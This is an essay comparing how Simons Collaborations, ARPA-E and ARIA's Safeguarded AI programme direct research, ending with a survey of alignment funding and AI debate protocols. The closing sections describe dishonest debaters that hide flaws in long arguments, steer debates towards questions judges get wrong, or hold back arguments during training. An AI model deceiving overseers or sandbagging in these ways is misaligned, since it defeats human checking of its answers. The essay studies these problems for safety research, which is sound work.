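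He published the thesis for comment and changed it in response. Critics worried that the theory might not suit real users, so he moved the first applications call from last to second.

### Choosing the theorists

ARIA opened the theory call on April 11, 2024 and promised decisions by July 10, in about a third of the time the Simons Foundation takes. The call had only one written stage, according to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's page of answers to applicants. Shortlisted applicants then met Dalrymple before the final selection, as ARIA had announced.

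In its 2024 call, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asked applicants to define their problem by formal criteria, which in practice meant stating the theorems they hoped to prove. Applicants also had to explain how the project differed from what they would have worked on without ARIA's money. This requirement addresses the funding's counterfactual effect more directly than the Simons Foundation's condition that its support be critical.

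ARIA discouraged joint bids from several institutions, especially if the groups were unlikely to work together about once a week. It preferred people who would spend most of their time on the project and was willing to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time, whereas a Simons grant mostly pays for young researchers.

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22. If the first year's budget stayed at £3.5 million, the average was about £159,000 per team.

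The teams were to produce one joint document, a "dissertation-length" definition of languages for models, specifications and proofs. A power grid, for example, combines continuous physics, random weather and computer programs, which mathematicians normally describe in separate, incompatible languages. ARIA compared its ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. ARIA planned to choose one theorist as the document's lead author at the end of the first phase.

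### What the manager could change without a competition

ARIA funded the first theory projects only until September 2025, but it was flexible about which problems they worked on. If a team's problem turned out to be badly stated or too hard, the team could switch to another without a new competition, after discussing it with Dalrymple and probably with the other teams. He expected that switching might make sense every quarter or even every month.

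The teams also met at quarterly workshops. Twice a year, every team reported in a confidential survey how well the others collaborated, and ARIA checked whether teams were using one another's results. A Simons director can also redirect research, but researchers in a Simons collaboration do not normally tell the funder every six months whether their colleagues are cooperating.

Existing teams had to reapply for second-year funding alongside new applicants, and the total budget was smaller. So Dalrymple could not extend a project just because he liked it. But ARIA could decide not to offer a second year.

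The managers also serve limited terms, usually three years with a possible two more, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). The article argues that the limit forces them to cut projects that aren't working and put more into promising ones. It is also a recruitment advertisement, so it describes the ideal. Safeguarded AI is a good case for checking whether managers do this in practice.

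### Cancelling the machine learning area

Under the machine learning plan, one non-profit institution would receive £18 million to train specialised AI systems that could write models and find proofs. ARIA had already funded a first phase in which up to five teams spent 3.5 months preparing full proposals.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why nobody would get the money. Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he had expected, and he thought general-purpose AI would probably soon be able to do most of what the specialised team was supposed to develop. He had told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved it in a call.

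Dalrymple admitted he had not considered that he could stop so close to the deadline. Even a manager with wide powers may follow a procedure until someone reminds him that he doesn't have to. The admission also shows that the decision was not his alone.

The forecast behind the decision looks right. Within a year, OpenAI's general model had produced the Unique Games proof and its Lean version. An £18 million team starting in early 2026 would have struggled to offer anything comparable. The decision hurt the teams that had spent months preparing for the competition, which ended without a winner.

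### A new manager and a turn to cybersecurity

By April 2025 ARIA had funded nine teams in the applications area, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Early in 2026 ARIA changed this area too, dropping the planned second phase and moving the main focus to cybersecurity. It let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few.

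ARIA said AI had advanced faster than the agency had projected. ARIA had also assumed that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, and it now said this was false. Demonstrating a safer way to release powerful AI was less useful if companies were already releasing it in the ordinary way.

By the end of April, Dalrymple had moved to an advisory role after almost three years, and Nora Ammann had replaced him. She had been the programme's technical specialist since before it began, so ARIA didn't lose much knowledge in the change. Kathleen Fisher had become ARIA's chief executive that February. At DARPA she had led HACMS, a programme that used mathematical proofs to protect aircraft software from hackers. In 2025, Dalrymple was already citing HACMS as a model for Safeguarded AI's new direction.

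In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis published in May 2026, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million had moved to the scaffolding area, now called "tooling". She also gave a political reason for the change of aim, which was that an early international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead help society withstand the effects of advanced AI, starting with more secure software.

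In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published in SoTA Letters, she argued for the change. AI can now find security holes that experts missed for decades, and defenders who repair them one at a time will always be behind. A proof can rule out a whole class of holes at once. But proofs used to take too much work. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann cited a 2025 test in which ordinary AI models wrote verified code for 82% of tasks in one proof language, though only 27% in another.

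ARIA invited bids for £20 million by July 1, 2026. By November it had chosen eight projects worth £22 million, on targets such as the containment of AI agents and the code in Android devices. The projects average £2.75 million each, about 17 times what a theory team could expect in its first year. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and an outside group attacks what they build, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA has kept the call open but can pause it or close it early.

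The advertised scaffolding budgets, the extra £18 million and the cybersecurity awards add up to £64 million, more than the original total of £59 million, even without the nine earlier applications teams. Either some earlier budgets must have shrunk, or ARIA has added money without changing the headline figure.

The leadership may have changed again. In June 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed Ammann as Programme Director. By early December the equivalent page no longer listed her or anyone else in that post and gave no explanation, though it still listed Dalrymple as technical adviser. ARIA had also moved the programme from a research area called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". In September the agency's chair, Matt Clifford, resigned after an MP raised a conflict of interest over his new job at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt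 Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). There is no sign that his resignation affected the programme.

### What the theorists produced

There is much less public evidence here than for the changes of plan. In May 2026, nearly two years after the theorists were chosen, Ammann still described the common definition of the languages as something the programme aimed to deliver. Her reading list includes an April 2026 paper on Lyapunov functions by two of the funded theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers. Lyapunov functions are scores that fall as a system settles down and so certify that it is stable. Capucci and Myers studied how to combine these certificates for the parts of a system, using proofs in which each part may assume that its neighbours behave well. The programme badly needs this, because nobody will find a certificate for an entire power grid all at once.

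The same list includes papers by Giacobbe and by Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who also leads a funded team. The papers date from 2024 and 2020, too early for ARIA to have contributed much to them.

ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least 11 of the 22 theory projects as active and at least 7 as closed in September 2026. The closed projects included Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning-theoretic AI safety, probably the closest of the 22 to alignment theory. ARIA gave no reasons, and the closed projects did not necessarily fail, since the first contracts were short from the beginning. Still, a good part of the original group had left within about two years, whereas no known Simons Collaboration has ended before its seventh year.

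### Can anyone specify safety for an open-ended task?

Dalrymple built the scaffolding area around the objection that safety in the real world cannot be formally defined. The medicine example avoids this problem because running out of medicine is easy to define. An AI that helps run a business can cause harm in many other ways, such as sending a misleading email or making a bad decision about staff, and a specification will miss any that nobody thought of.

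He agreed that people could not write down a complete list of what exists in the world, so he proposed building a flexible framework in which experts and AI systems could keep adding to the models and correcting them. A proof would also have to hold for a range of models, which gives some protection if the best guess is wrong.

This reply is reasonable for electricity grids but weaker for open-ended tasks, as Dalrymple seems to concede in his criteria for the first applications. He wanted fields where the science was settled, the important quantities were measurable and events were predictable in principle. Ammann made a similar concession about subjects such as climate and economics, where causes are uncertain and the aim might have to be consistency between models rather than correctness.

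Using AI to help with the models also raises again the question of how far to trust the AI. The checker can detect a false proof but not a badly chosen definition of harm. People have to find such definitions themselves, in work that AI produces much faster than they can. Ammann acknowledged in her thesis that the programme's success still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are.

Cybersecurity makes the problem easier. A team at the organisation behind Lean recently used AI to verify a version of zlib, a very common program for compressing files. The main property fits on one line:

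decompress(compress(x)) = x, for every file x

Few safety questions are this clear. ARIA moved to cybersecurity because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of the threat. It didn't say that the original objection was right, but the programme now does most of its practical work where that objection is weakest. Ammann wrote that even there, getting the specification right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

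### The same mathematics as a Simons Collaboration

A Simons Collaboration could not have hired the same people. Six of the 22 projects had leaders who worked outside universities, at small companies and non-profits or independently, including Capucci and Myers, who could not have received a share of a Simons grant. Only one project leader, Alexandra Silva of Cornell, was listed with a North American university, so hardly any of them could have directed a collaboration.

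A Simons collaboration would have provided money more slowly but for longer. ARIA's £3.5 million for the first year was about $4.4 million at the time, more than twice what an MPS collaboration can spend annually. But the ARIA teams had to reapply after little more than a year, while a collaboration would have had four secure years and very likely seven. That security matters a lot to mathematicians trying to join several theories into one.

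It is harder to say whether an outside manager or a collaboration director would have been more likely to produce a common language. Unlike the groups in the Many Electron Problem, which could each keep their own method, ARIA's theorists were supposed to end up with one system, so some of them would have to give up their preferred approach. An outside manager can make that decision more easily than a director who will be working for years with the people whose approach was rejected. But ARIA had the manager, the workshops and the plan for a lead author, and the definition was still unfinished in May 2026.

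The major changes of 2025 and 2026 are the best evidence for what a manager can do, but they mostly affected work outside the theory. The programme cancelled an £18 million machine learning competition and stopped working with hospitals and grid operators. A collaboration of mathematicians would not have had that competition or those partners. When ARIA announced the change of manager, it promised that the scaffolding teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same.

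The theorists lost the original purpose of their work, or at least saw it become secondary. They had joined a programme meant to persuade the world to keep its most powerful AI behind gatekeepers, and two years later its main demonstrations were about secure software. Professors in charge of their own grant could have kept to the first aim, but they would have had less reason to notice if AI progress had made their plan obsolete, and nobody above them to ask whether they should stop.

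## Research directed by its own scientists and research directed by a programme manager

ARIA changed the plan of Safeguarded AI twice within about six months, while the professors in a Simons Collaboration can keep to their plan for seven years. The table compares who makes the main decisions in each. It also includes ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy technology and began work in 2009 on DARPA's model. Researchers have analysed ARPA-E's internal project records in detail, and DARPA has almost never allowed such analysis of its own.

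| Decision | Simons Collaboration | ARPA-E | Safeguarded AI's theory teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the question | The professors who apply; the foundation chooses among their proposals | A programme manager, with the agency leaders' approval | Dalrymple, with ARIA's approval |
| Picks the people | The director and a core group, before the foundation judges the team | The manager recommends, after outside reviews; the agency's head decides | ARIA, after shortlisted applicants met Dalrymple |
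| Changes the work midway | The collaboration director | The manager, as often as every quarter | The teams, after discussion with Dalrymple; ARIA controlled the money |
| Judges progress | The director, then the foundation in year four | The manager, every quarter | ARIA, through quarterly workshops and surveys twice a year |
| Ends the work | The foundation, after year four or year seven | The agency's head, on the manager's recommendation | ARIA, by not offering a second year |

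In ARPA-E's focused programmes, one person decides "what problem to solve and why", according to the agency's head, quoted in Executive Gov. That person is usually a scientist or engineer who has left a university or company for three to five years and will later return to one. The Simons Foundation also uses a lot of discretion when it picks two or three groups a year, so the two forms differ most once research is under way. When a line of work disappoints, a collaboration director has to take money away from a colleague, whereas a programme manager has no share in the research and will soon leave the job.

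Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, list the ARPA model's four practices: keeping the organisation flexible, and having managers design their own programmes, select the projects and manage them closely. They suggest that these practices work best together, so a funder that copied only one would gain less. If they are right, adding quarterly milestones to a Simons grant could make it worse, but nobody has tested the idea. The US Energy Department's renewable energy office has copied several of the practices, including agreements that it can end early. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe these changes in *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) but don't compare results before and after.

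### What the Simons groups had in common

All six groups had established leaders, and most of their money went to young researchers and meetings. For most of the groups, a recent development had also made progress look likely.

| Collaboration | Opening before the grant | Main product | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It from Qubit | The firewall argument (2012) and the link to error-correcting codes (2014) | A shared language | By what researchers in each field now know |
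| Many Electron Problem | An earlier network on computational methods, from 2011 | A benchmark | By running another method on the same case |
| Algorithms and Geometry | No single recent discovery | Theorems and algorithms | By proof |
| Wave Turbulence | Derivations of the wave kinetic equation for short times | Theorems and experiments | By proof and by measurement |
| Algorithmic Fairness | The impossibility proofs (2016) and multicalibration (2017) | Definitions | By whether they block known ways of cheating |
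| Physics of Learning | Fast progress in AI that no theory explained | Formulas for what networks do | By comparison with trained networks |

The openings are weaker evidence than they look, because the foundation requires a significant new development and every successful applicant will therefore describe one. Any field that later does well also has some earlier paper that looks like its beginning. Nobody outside the foundation can check whether the groups it rejected had worse openings. The Algorithms and Geometry collaboration did well although its most famous conjecture was already 12 years old.

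Multicalibration, the theory of image generators and the link to error-correcting codes all came before the grants. So these collaborations mostly spread and extended ideas that a few people already had, which is useful but different from producing the first idea.

A technology usually improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the easy gains run out. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues recommend the ARPA model for technologies near the start of this curve, where they think programme managers do best. At that stage an idea exists but few people have worked on it. A good Simons topic is at a similar stage, except that the foundation wants understanding and an ARPA agency wants something people can use.

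The groups differ more in what they produced than in where they started, and some of their products would suit a programme manager better than others. The Many Electron Problem would have been the easiest to manage. A manager could have set a target for the error in the energy, paid several teams to reach it and compared their results every few months. Wave Turbulence also had a natural measure, the fraction of the kinetic time for which a proof holds, but a manager who checked it every quarter between the proofs of 2021 and 2023 would have seen no change.

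A definition is even harder, because nobody knew what to measure until the fairness group had one. A manager could have paid for work on definitions, but neither the manager nor the professors could have made anyone else accept them.

Programme managers, like researchers, build a shared language between scientists. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues quote a DARPA manager who said in an interview, "You get communities together that don't naturally talk". They also cite a 2015 study by Colatat, which found that MIT researchers funded by DARPA were more likely to form new collaborations than those funded by other agencies. So who directs the research probably matters less than whether someone insists that researchers who don't know each other meet.

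### The cost of spreading a project over many universities

A Simons Collaboration can have a dozen institutions, and research on other grants suggests that involving many institutions weakens a project's results. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities did less to coordinate their work and had fewer good outcomes, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. The lack of coordination statistically accounted for the weaker results. Dividing up responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators were the activities that best predicted success.

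In an earlier study of 62 projects, published in 2005, Cummings and Kiesler found the same harm from adding universities but none from adding disciplines. Bringing people together in person reduced the harm somewhat. Neither study was an experiment, and projects that needed many universities may also have had harder problems, which would make distance look more harmful than it is.

Theorists face this problem too, even though they have no telescope to share and no laboratory schedule to agree on. *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (Cummings, 2010) gives reasons for the effect of distance that have little to do with equipment, including less informal conversation, less common ground, less awareness of what others are doing, and more delays and misunderstandings. Theorists depend on conversation at least as much as experimenters do. Cummings also looked at differences between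 institutions, such as which journals count and who appears as first author. A group that mixes mathematicians with physicists will have these differences even inside one university.

Video calls have probably made coordination easier since then. In a more recent paper on dispersed teams, Mors and colleagues accept that better technology helps, but they still list time zones, misunderstandings and conflicting incentives as causes of delay.

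One large group in one building was seldom the alternative to the foundation's grants, so these studies don't show that the grants are a mistake. Few people knew both gravity and quantum information in 2015, and they worked in different places. The relevant alternative is the one Andrew Millis described, separate grants to the same professors with no duty to meet, which Cummings and Kiesler did not study. Their results support the foundation's insistence on meetings and suggest that Algorithms and Geometry was wise to start with institutions close together. Adding a famous professor at a thirteenth university mainly for prestige probably makes a collaboration worse.

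Managed programmes also have difficulty with coordination. Given this evidence, ARIA's reluctance to fund joint bids looks sensible, but its 22 separate teams still had to coordinate later to produce one common document.

### How managers choose projects

ARPA-E asks outside experts to score each proposal from 1 to 5, and its managers may then overrule the scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines how managers use this discretion by identifying which of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 would have won if the agency had ranked them by score alone. One battery programme, for example, funded 9 of its 74 proposals, so the cut-off was the ninth-highest average score.

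Of 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% had an average reviewer score below the cut-off. An extra point in that average still raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if the agency had followed the ranking strictly. Among proposals with the same average, managers preferred those on which the reviewers disagreed. One enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal, while one hostile reviewer did it little harm. Managers also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", a word that appeared in only 2% of reviews.

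The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others in producing papers, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. That sounds like a success for the managers, but the sample is small. The chance of at least one publication was 5.5 percentage points lower for low-scoring projects, with a standard error of 7.6. The usual 95% range is therefore

−5.5 ± 1.96 × 7.6

or from about 20 points worse to 9 points better. There was also one clear exception. Projects that would have failed a ranking by their lowest score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application.

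More importantly, Goldstein and Kearney could not observe what happened to the high-scoring proposals that managers turned down. If those would have produced twice as much as the funded ones, the managers chose badly, but the data would not show it. Kearney also invests with a firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E, so he is not entirely neutral.

This evidence applies fairly well to theory, because it is about how experts judge new ideas. The National Academies cite a randomised study in which evaluators gave lower scores to very novel proposals, and there is no obvious reason to expect mathematicians to score differently. The evidence supports discretion in choosing projects, which the Simons Foundation also has, since its published rules don't commit it to ranking applicants by score. It doesn't show whether an outsider should direct the work afterwards.

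### How often managers change or stop a project

ARPA-E stopped only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%, although programme managers have a reputation for stopping weak projects quickly. Its managers review each project every quarter and rate it green, yellow or red. By law, they must recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies.

None of the eleven known Simons reviews ended in a refusal, but this is weak evidence that foundations are more lenient than programme managers. If Simons refused collaborations at ARPA-E's rate, there would still be about a 53% chance of eleven renewals in a row. The comparison is crude, because ending a grant with 17 professors is a bigger step than ending one company's battery project.

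Much more often, ARPA-E's managers adjust projects. At least 45% of projects had milestones added or removed, and the true figure is probably higher because the database did not record every change. On average, budgets rose by $0.2 million and projects gained half a year. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that these changes depended more on poor performance than on strong performance. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer early results than others that ended up a similar size. The managers may have correctly identified the weak projects, or the cuts may have caused some of the shortfall. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that close management lets an agency take more risk at the start, which is plausible if the agency can limit its losses later.

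The quarterly ratings show why patience matters even in engineering. A project rated red had a 34% chance of a better rating the next quarter, so a manager who stopped every project as soon as it was rated red would have stopped many that were about to improve.

The National Academies found that 70% of projects changed manager at least once, and that this made no measurable difference to whether they finished early or in good standing. This is mildly reassuring about the handover at Safeguarded AI. But a new manager can quickly read a battery project's written targets, while the people working on an unfinished theory may not have written down most of their reasons for continuing it.

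The main difficulty in applying this evidence to theory is that progress in theory is hard to measure. In 2010 ARPA-E started a programme on storing electricity for the grid and required a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. It is easy to tell whether a team is getting closer to a target like that. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the ARPA model is a poor choice for basic research because its intermediate goals are so hard to define. They doubt that the model would suit even the US BRAIN Initiative, which has a clear mission, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain.

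They may make this distinction a little too sharp, since the Many Electron Problem was basic research with measurable errors. DARPA has also managed its own projects in very different ways. In the 1960s and 1990s, it announced broad areas and funded good people, much as the Simons Foundation does. Under its directors of 1975–1977 and 2001–2008, it used strict milestones to decide whether a project would continue. Between 2001 and 2008, the share of its money that went to academic researchers fell by half, partly because of the milestones and partly because the agency was turning towards military applications. A manager who wanted to fund theorists would still do better to copy the DARPA of the 1960s.

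### Long grants that tolerate failure

The best evidence for letting scientists direct their own research comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, chooses people instead of projects, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly gives shorter grants for aims the scientist set out in advance.

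Howard Hughes picks exceptional people, so a simple comparison could not have isolated the effect of the appointment. The study therefore matched 73 of its investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, weighted the second group to resemble the first, and compared how each group's output changed over time. The Howard Hughes appointment increased the number of papers investigators published by an estimated 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before. One would expect more hits and more failures if the scientists were taking more risks.

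The matching can't remove every difference. Howard Hughes may have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. Its investigators gained money and prestige along with their freedom, and all three could have helped.

The result should apply to theory in one respect, because a hard theorem can easily take longer than a three-year grant. It applies less well in two others. Howard Hughes funds individuals who can follow any idea they like, while a Simons group has promised to work on one problem together. And most of a Simons grant pays young researchers, who usually have contracts of two or three years and need papers before they apply for their next job, so a seven-year grant gives security mainly to professors who already have tenure. Offering some postdocs five-year posts would encourage more risk-taking, though the grant could then pay for fewer postdocs.

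The study is also weaker evidence against the ARPA model than it first appears. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, who include one of the study's authors, argue that an ARPA agency gives the freedom to explore to the programme manager. An ARPA-E manager may spend up to 18 months of a three-year term talking to researchers and designing a single programme. The researchers lose some independence, but the manager is still exploring. This works only if the manager is at least as good at finding new directions as the researchers would have been.

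### What a manager can do that professors can't

Programme managers can see a whole field and fund what is missing from it. ARPA-E's managers look for subjects that other funders have neglected, and they often support several rival approaches to the same target. An outside reviewer who sees only a few proposals can't judge whether the whole set makes sense.

Professors have less reason to fill such gaps if the work won't help their careers. Franzoni and Stephan reviewed research on risk in science and concluded that most of it suggests the reward system discourages risky projects. A manager can pay people, including those outside universities, to do risky or unrewarded work, although this won't get a young theorist a permanent job afterwards.

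The other large advantage of a programme manager is the ability to change course. When general AI models overtook ARIA's plan for a specialised one, the agency could drop the plan. A collaboration director who reached the same conclusion would have had to tell a dozen colleagues that their postdocs had no funding.

However, a manager may commit a whole programme to one wrong idea. The usual safeguards are rival teams, limited terms and superiors who have to approve the plan. At ARPA-E, colleagues also criticise each new programme before it starts. These safeguards help much less against a wrong goal than against bad methods, because all the rival teams are working towards the same goal. Every team in Safeguarded AI originally depended on Dalrymple's judgement that mathematical guarantees were the right aim.

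Large agencies have a better defence because they employ many managers who disagree. DARPA has about 100 and ARPA-E about 15. If one wastes $30 million on a bad idea, the others are still working on something else. A small funder with one manager for a whole field lacks this protection and would do better to hire two people with conflicting views, even if each had half the money.

### What professors know that a manager may not

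Professors work on the problems themselves, so they are more likely than a programme manager to notice when one has become solvable. The founders of It from Qubit knew that error-correcting codes had appeared in the theory of gravity because some of them were reading and writing the papers about it. A manager could have learned this from them, but only by finding the right people and understanding why they were excited.

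Scientists who direct their own research can also recognise a good result that nobody planned. The black hole calculations of 2019 were not on It from Qubit's project list, and the nearest neighbour algorithm came out of a conjecture that turned out to be false. A manager with strict milestones might have sent both groups back to their listed tasks. A good manager would have let them continue, but only after understanding what they had found, and in pure theory this may take as long as doing the work.

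The complaint that collaborations reward established names is largely correct, given the foundation's criteria. ARPA-E's managers seem to care less about reputation. In the 2024 study, reviewers' scores for scientific merit and likely impact predicted which proposals the managers chose, while scores for the applicants' qualifications had little or no connection with those choices.

The foundation's defenders can reply that the famous professors mainly pass the money on. That is true, but the professors also choose whom to hire and what to work on. A stronger reply is that a well-known director attracts people who would not travel for an unknown one. The It from Qubit collaboration admitted many outsiders to its events, including two of the five people behind the 2019 papers. A collaboration can help people who would never appear on its application if it leads to open schools and meetings,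 but if it meets only in private, it mostly adds to advantages its members already have.

Professors also have a conflict of interest when they decide that their own subject deserves seven more years, and neither reputation nor expertise removes it. A reviewer with no ties to the group could help at the year-four review, if the foundation published at least a summary of the reasons for its decision.

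### A comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compares a group of professors with a programme manager directing research on the same problem. Cummings and Kiesler compared collaborations with one another, the ARPA-E papers have no comparison group of similar projects without managers, and the Howard Hughes study is about individual biologists. Using them to choose between the two forms means combining results from different fields, kinds of people and measures of success.

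A proper comparison would be hard because the outcomes that matter most are rare. Suppose that 1% of projects directed by professors led to a breakthrough, and 2% of those directed by managers did. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a study would need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

projects of each kind. The 18 collaborations that the Simons Foundation had in 2020 are far too few to reveal even a doubling of the success rate.

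The same research can also receive both kinds of funding. Simons and DARPA both supported Cengiz Pehlevan's 2026 paper, for example, and no later analysis could cleanly separate a programme manager's contribution to such a result from that of a group of professors.

A smaller experiment could still test part of the argument, Millis's original claim about making theorists meet. A funder with several finalists it considers equally good could randomly choose some to receive a collaboration and give the others the same money as separate grants. After four years, it could count how many members had written papers with people they had not worked with before, and ask outside experts to judge the work without knowing which kind of grant had funded it. To test managers as well, the funder could give a third group of finalists a manager with the power to move their money, though some of the professors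 might then refuse to take part.

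## Which open problems in alignment theory would meet the grant's conditions

The Simons Foundation does not seem to have funded a collaboration on AI alignment. The closest are Surya Ganguli's group on how neural networks learn and the group on fairness. Some members of the fairness group now also study AI systems whose aims differ from their users'. The foundation does not announce the letters of intent it receives, so someone may already have proposed an alignment collaboration, perhaps in the round that closed on October 29, 2026.

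A successful proposal would need a recent development that makes new progress possible, an early goal against which others can measure progress, and enough eligible professors. For some alignment problems, researchers would also need access to models that companies keep private.

### How the Alignment Project funds this work

Alignment theorists currently depend on other funders, such as the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government, launched this fund in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. New partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud company, ARIA, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences.

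The total is roughly what four Simons Collaborations receive in their first four years. UK AISI divided it among 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and recipients could also get cloud computing and credits for commercial models. The average award is somewhat more than one professor's share of a Simons grant over four years, but recipients have to spend it much faster. UK AISI's *How to apply* gives a default project length of one year and an expected length of 6 to 24 months for most projects.

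UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. Its published timetable allowed ten weeks between the first deadline and the decision, compared with eight months at the Simons Foundation. Each shortlisted team spent four weeks improving its proposal with help from a "research sponsor", and a separate panel then judged the revised proposal.

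The fund pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on agreed milestones. This is closer to an ARPA programme than to a Simons grant. It is awkward for pure theory, because a mathematician can spend three months on an approach that fails and have no other progress to report. But the fund accepts researchers from start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world, most of whom a Simons Collaboration could not pay.

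One award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are studying what rules and incentives would keep an AI system under control, including what it should be allowed to remember. A third went to Ganguli and Eva Silverstein of Stanford, for a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. Ganguli already had a Simons grant, so professors in that programme evidently seek other funding when they want to work directly on alignment.

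The fund also comes with a long list of problems, dozens of which are ready-made initial goals for a Simons proposal. According to *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, UK AISI plans to turn gaps in alignment research into well-defined questions for existing fields such as theoretical computer science, then pay experts who don't currently work on alignment to answer them.

The fund has since closed. Its first announcement promised another round in summer 2026, but UK AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. An applicant can therefore more easily argue that the Simons Foundation's support would be critical.

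### Debate between AI systems

Companies train AI systems partly by rewarding good answers, which requires someone to recognise them. That is hard when the answer is a whole research project. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second AI attack the first one's answer while a person judges. The two AIs narrow their disagreement step by step until the person has to decide only a small question.

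Theorists represent the judge as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question simple enough for a person. The problem is to find rules under which two debaters settle a complicated yes-or-no question correctly while asking the oracle few questions. The rules also have to work for debaters with limited computing power. The 2018 proposal assumed unlimited power. In 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out that when power is limited, a dishonest debater can produce a long argument containing a flaw that an equally powerful honest debater may be unable to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

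Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, avoids the difficulty for arguments that do not depend too delicately on any one piece of evidence. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) improves on it. In the new protocol, one debater, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims and states which of them are true. The other, Bob, either shows that the split is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of the smaller claims to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to assess.

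Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 are lies. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of finding a lie. If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single lie may be enough to make a false claim seem true, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets Bob point this out, and Alice then loses.

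Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity, or ρ. To calculate it, give each smaller claim a weight, so that every set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. With 66 supporting papers it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17:

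ρ = 66/17 ≈ 3.9

With 50 supporting papers one error is enough, each needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

If Bob chooses in proportion to the weights, he follows a lie with probability at least 1/ρ at each level. After d levels the probability is at least

(1/ρ)^d

With ρ = 4 and three levels, his chance of catching Alice in one run is 1 in 64, but about 300 runs raise his chance of catching her at least once to 99%. Checking everything would mean examining 99³ claims, or about 970,000.

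Honesty is now each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Under the 2025 protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend in a complicated way on how Alice was lying, and such a strategy is harder to learn through training. The guarantee also now holds for every individual question instead of only on average.

Li and colleagues then proved that no protocol can find a flaw with many fewer than ρ^d questions if it treats the judge as a black box. This is a good opening for a grant because it shows that theorists need to drop the black-box assumption and use something about how human judgments are structured. Li and colleagues mention one recent approach that their limit does not cover. It assumes the judge's answers have a simple algebraic form, but human opinions seem unlikely to have one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) drops the second debater and studies when one AI can prove its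 answer to a weak checker.

Early goals would be easy to set. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists ten open questions on debate, such as whether some factor in the amount of computation the 2025 protocol requires is necessary. The most important questions on the list are less precisely defined. One arises because a debater could learn to steer every argument towards a question that people reliably get wrong. Another arises because a debater might hold back its best arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them.

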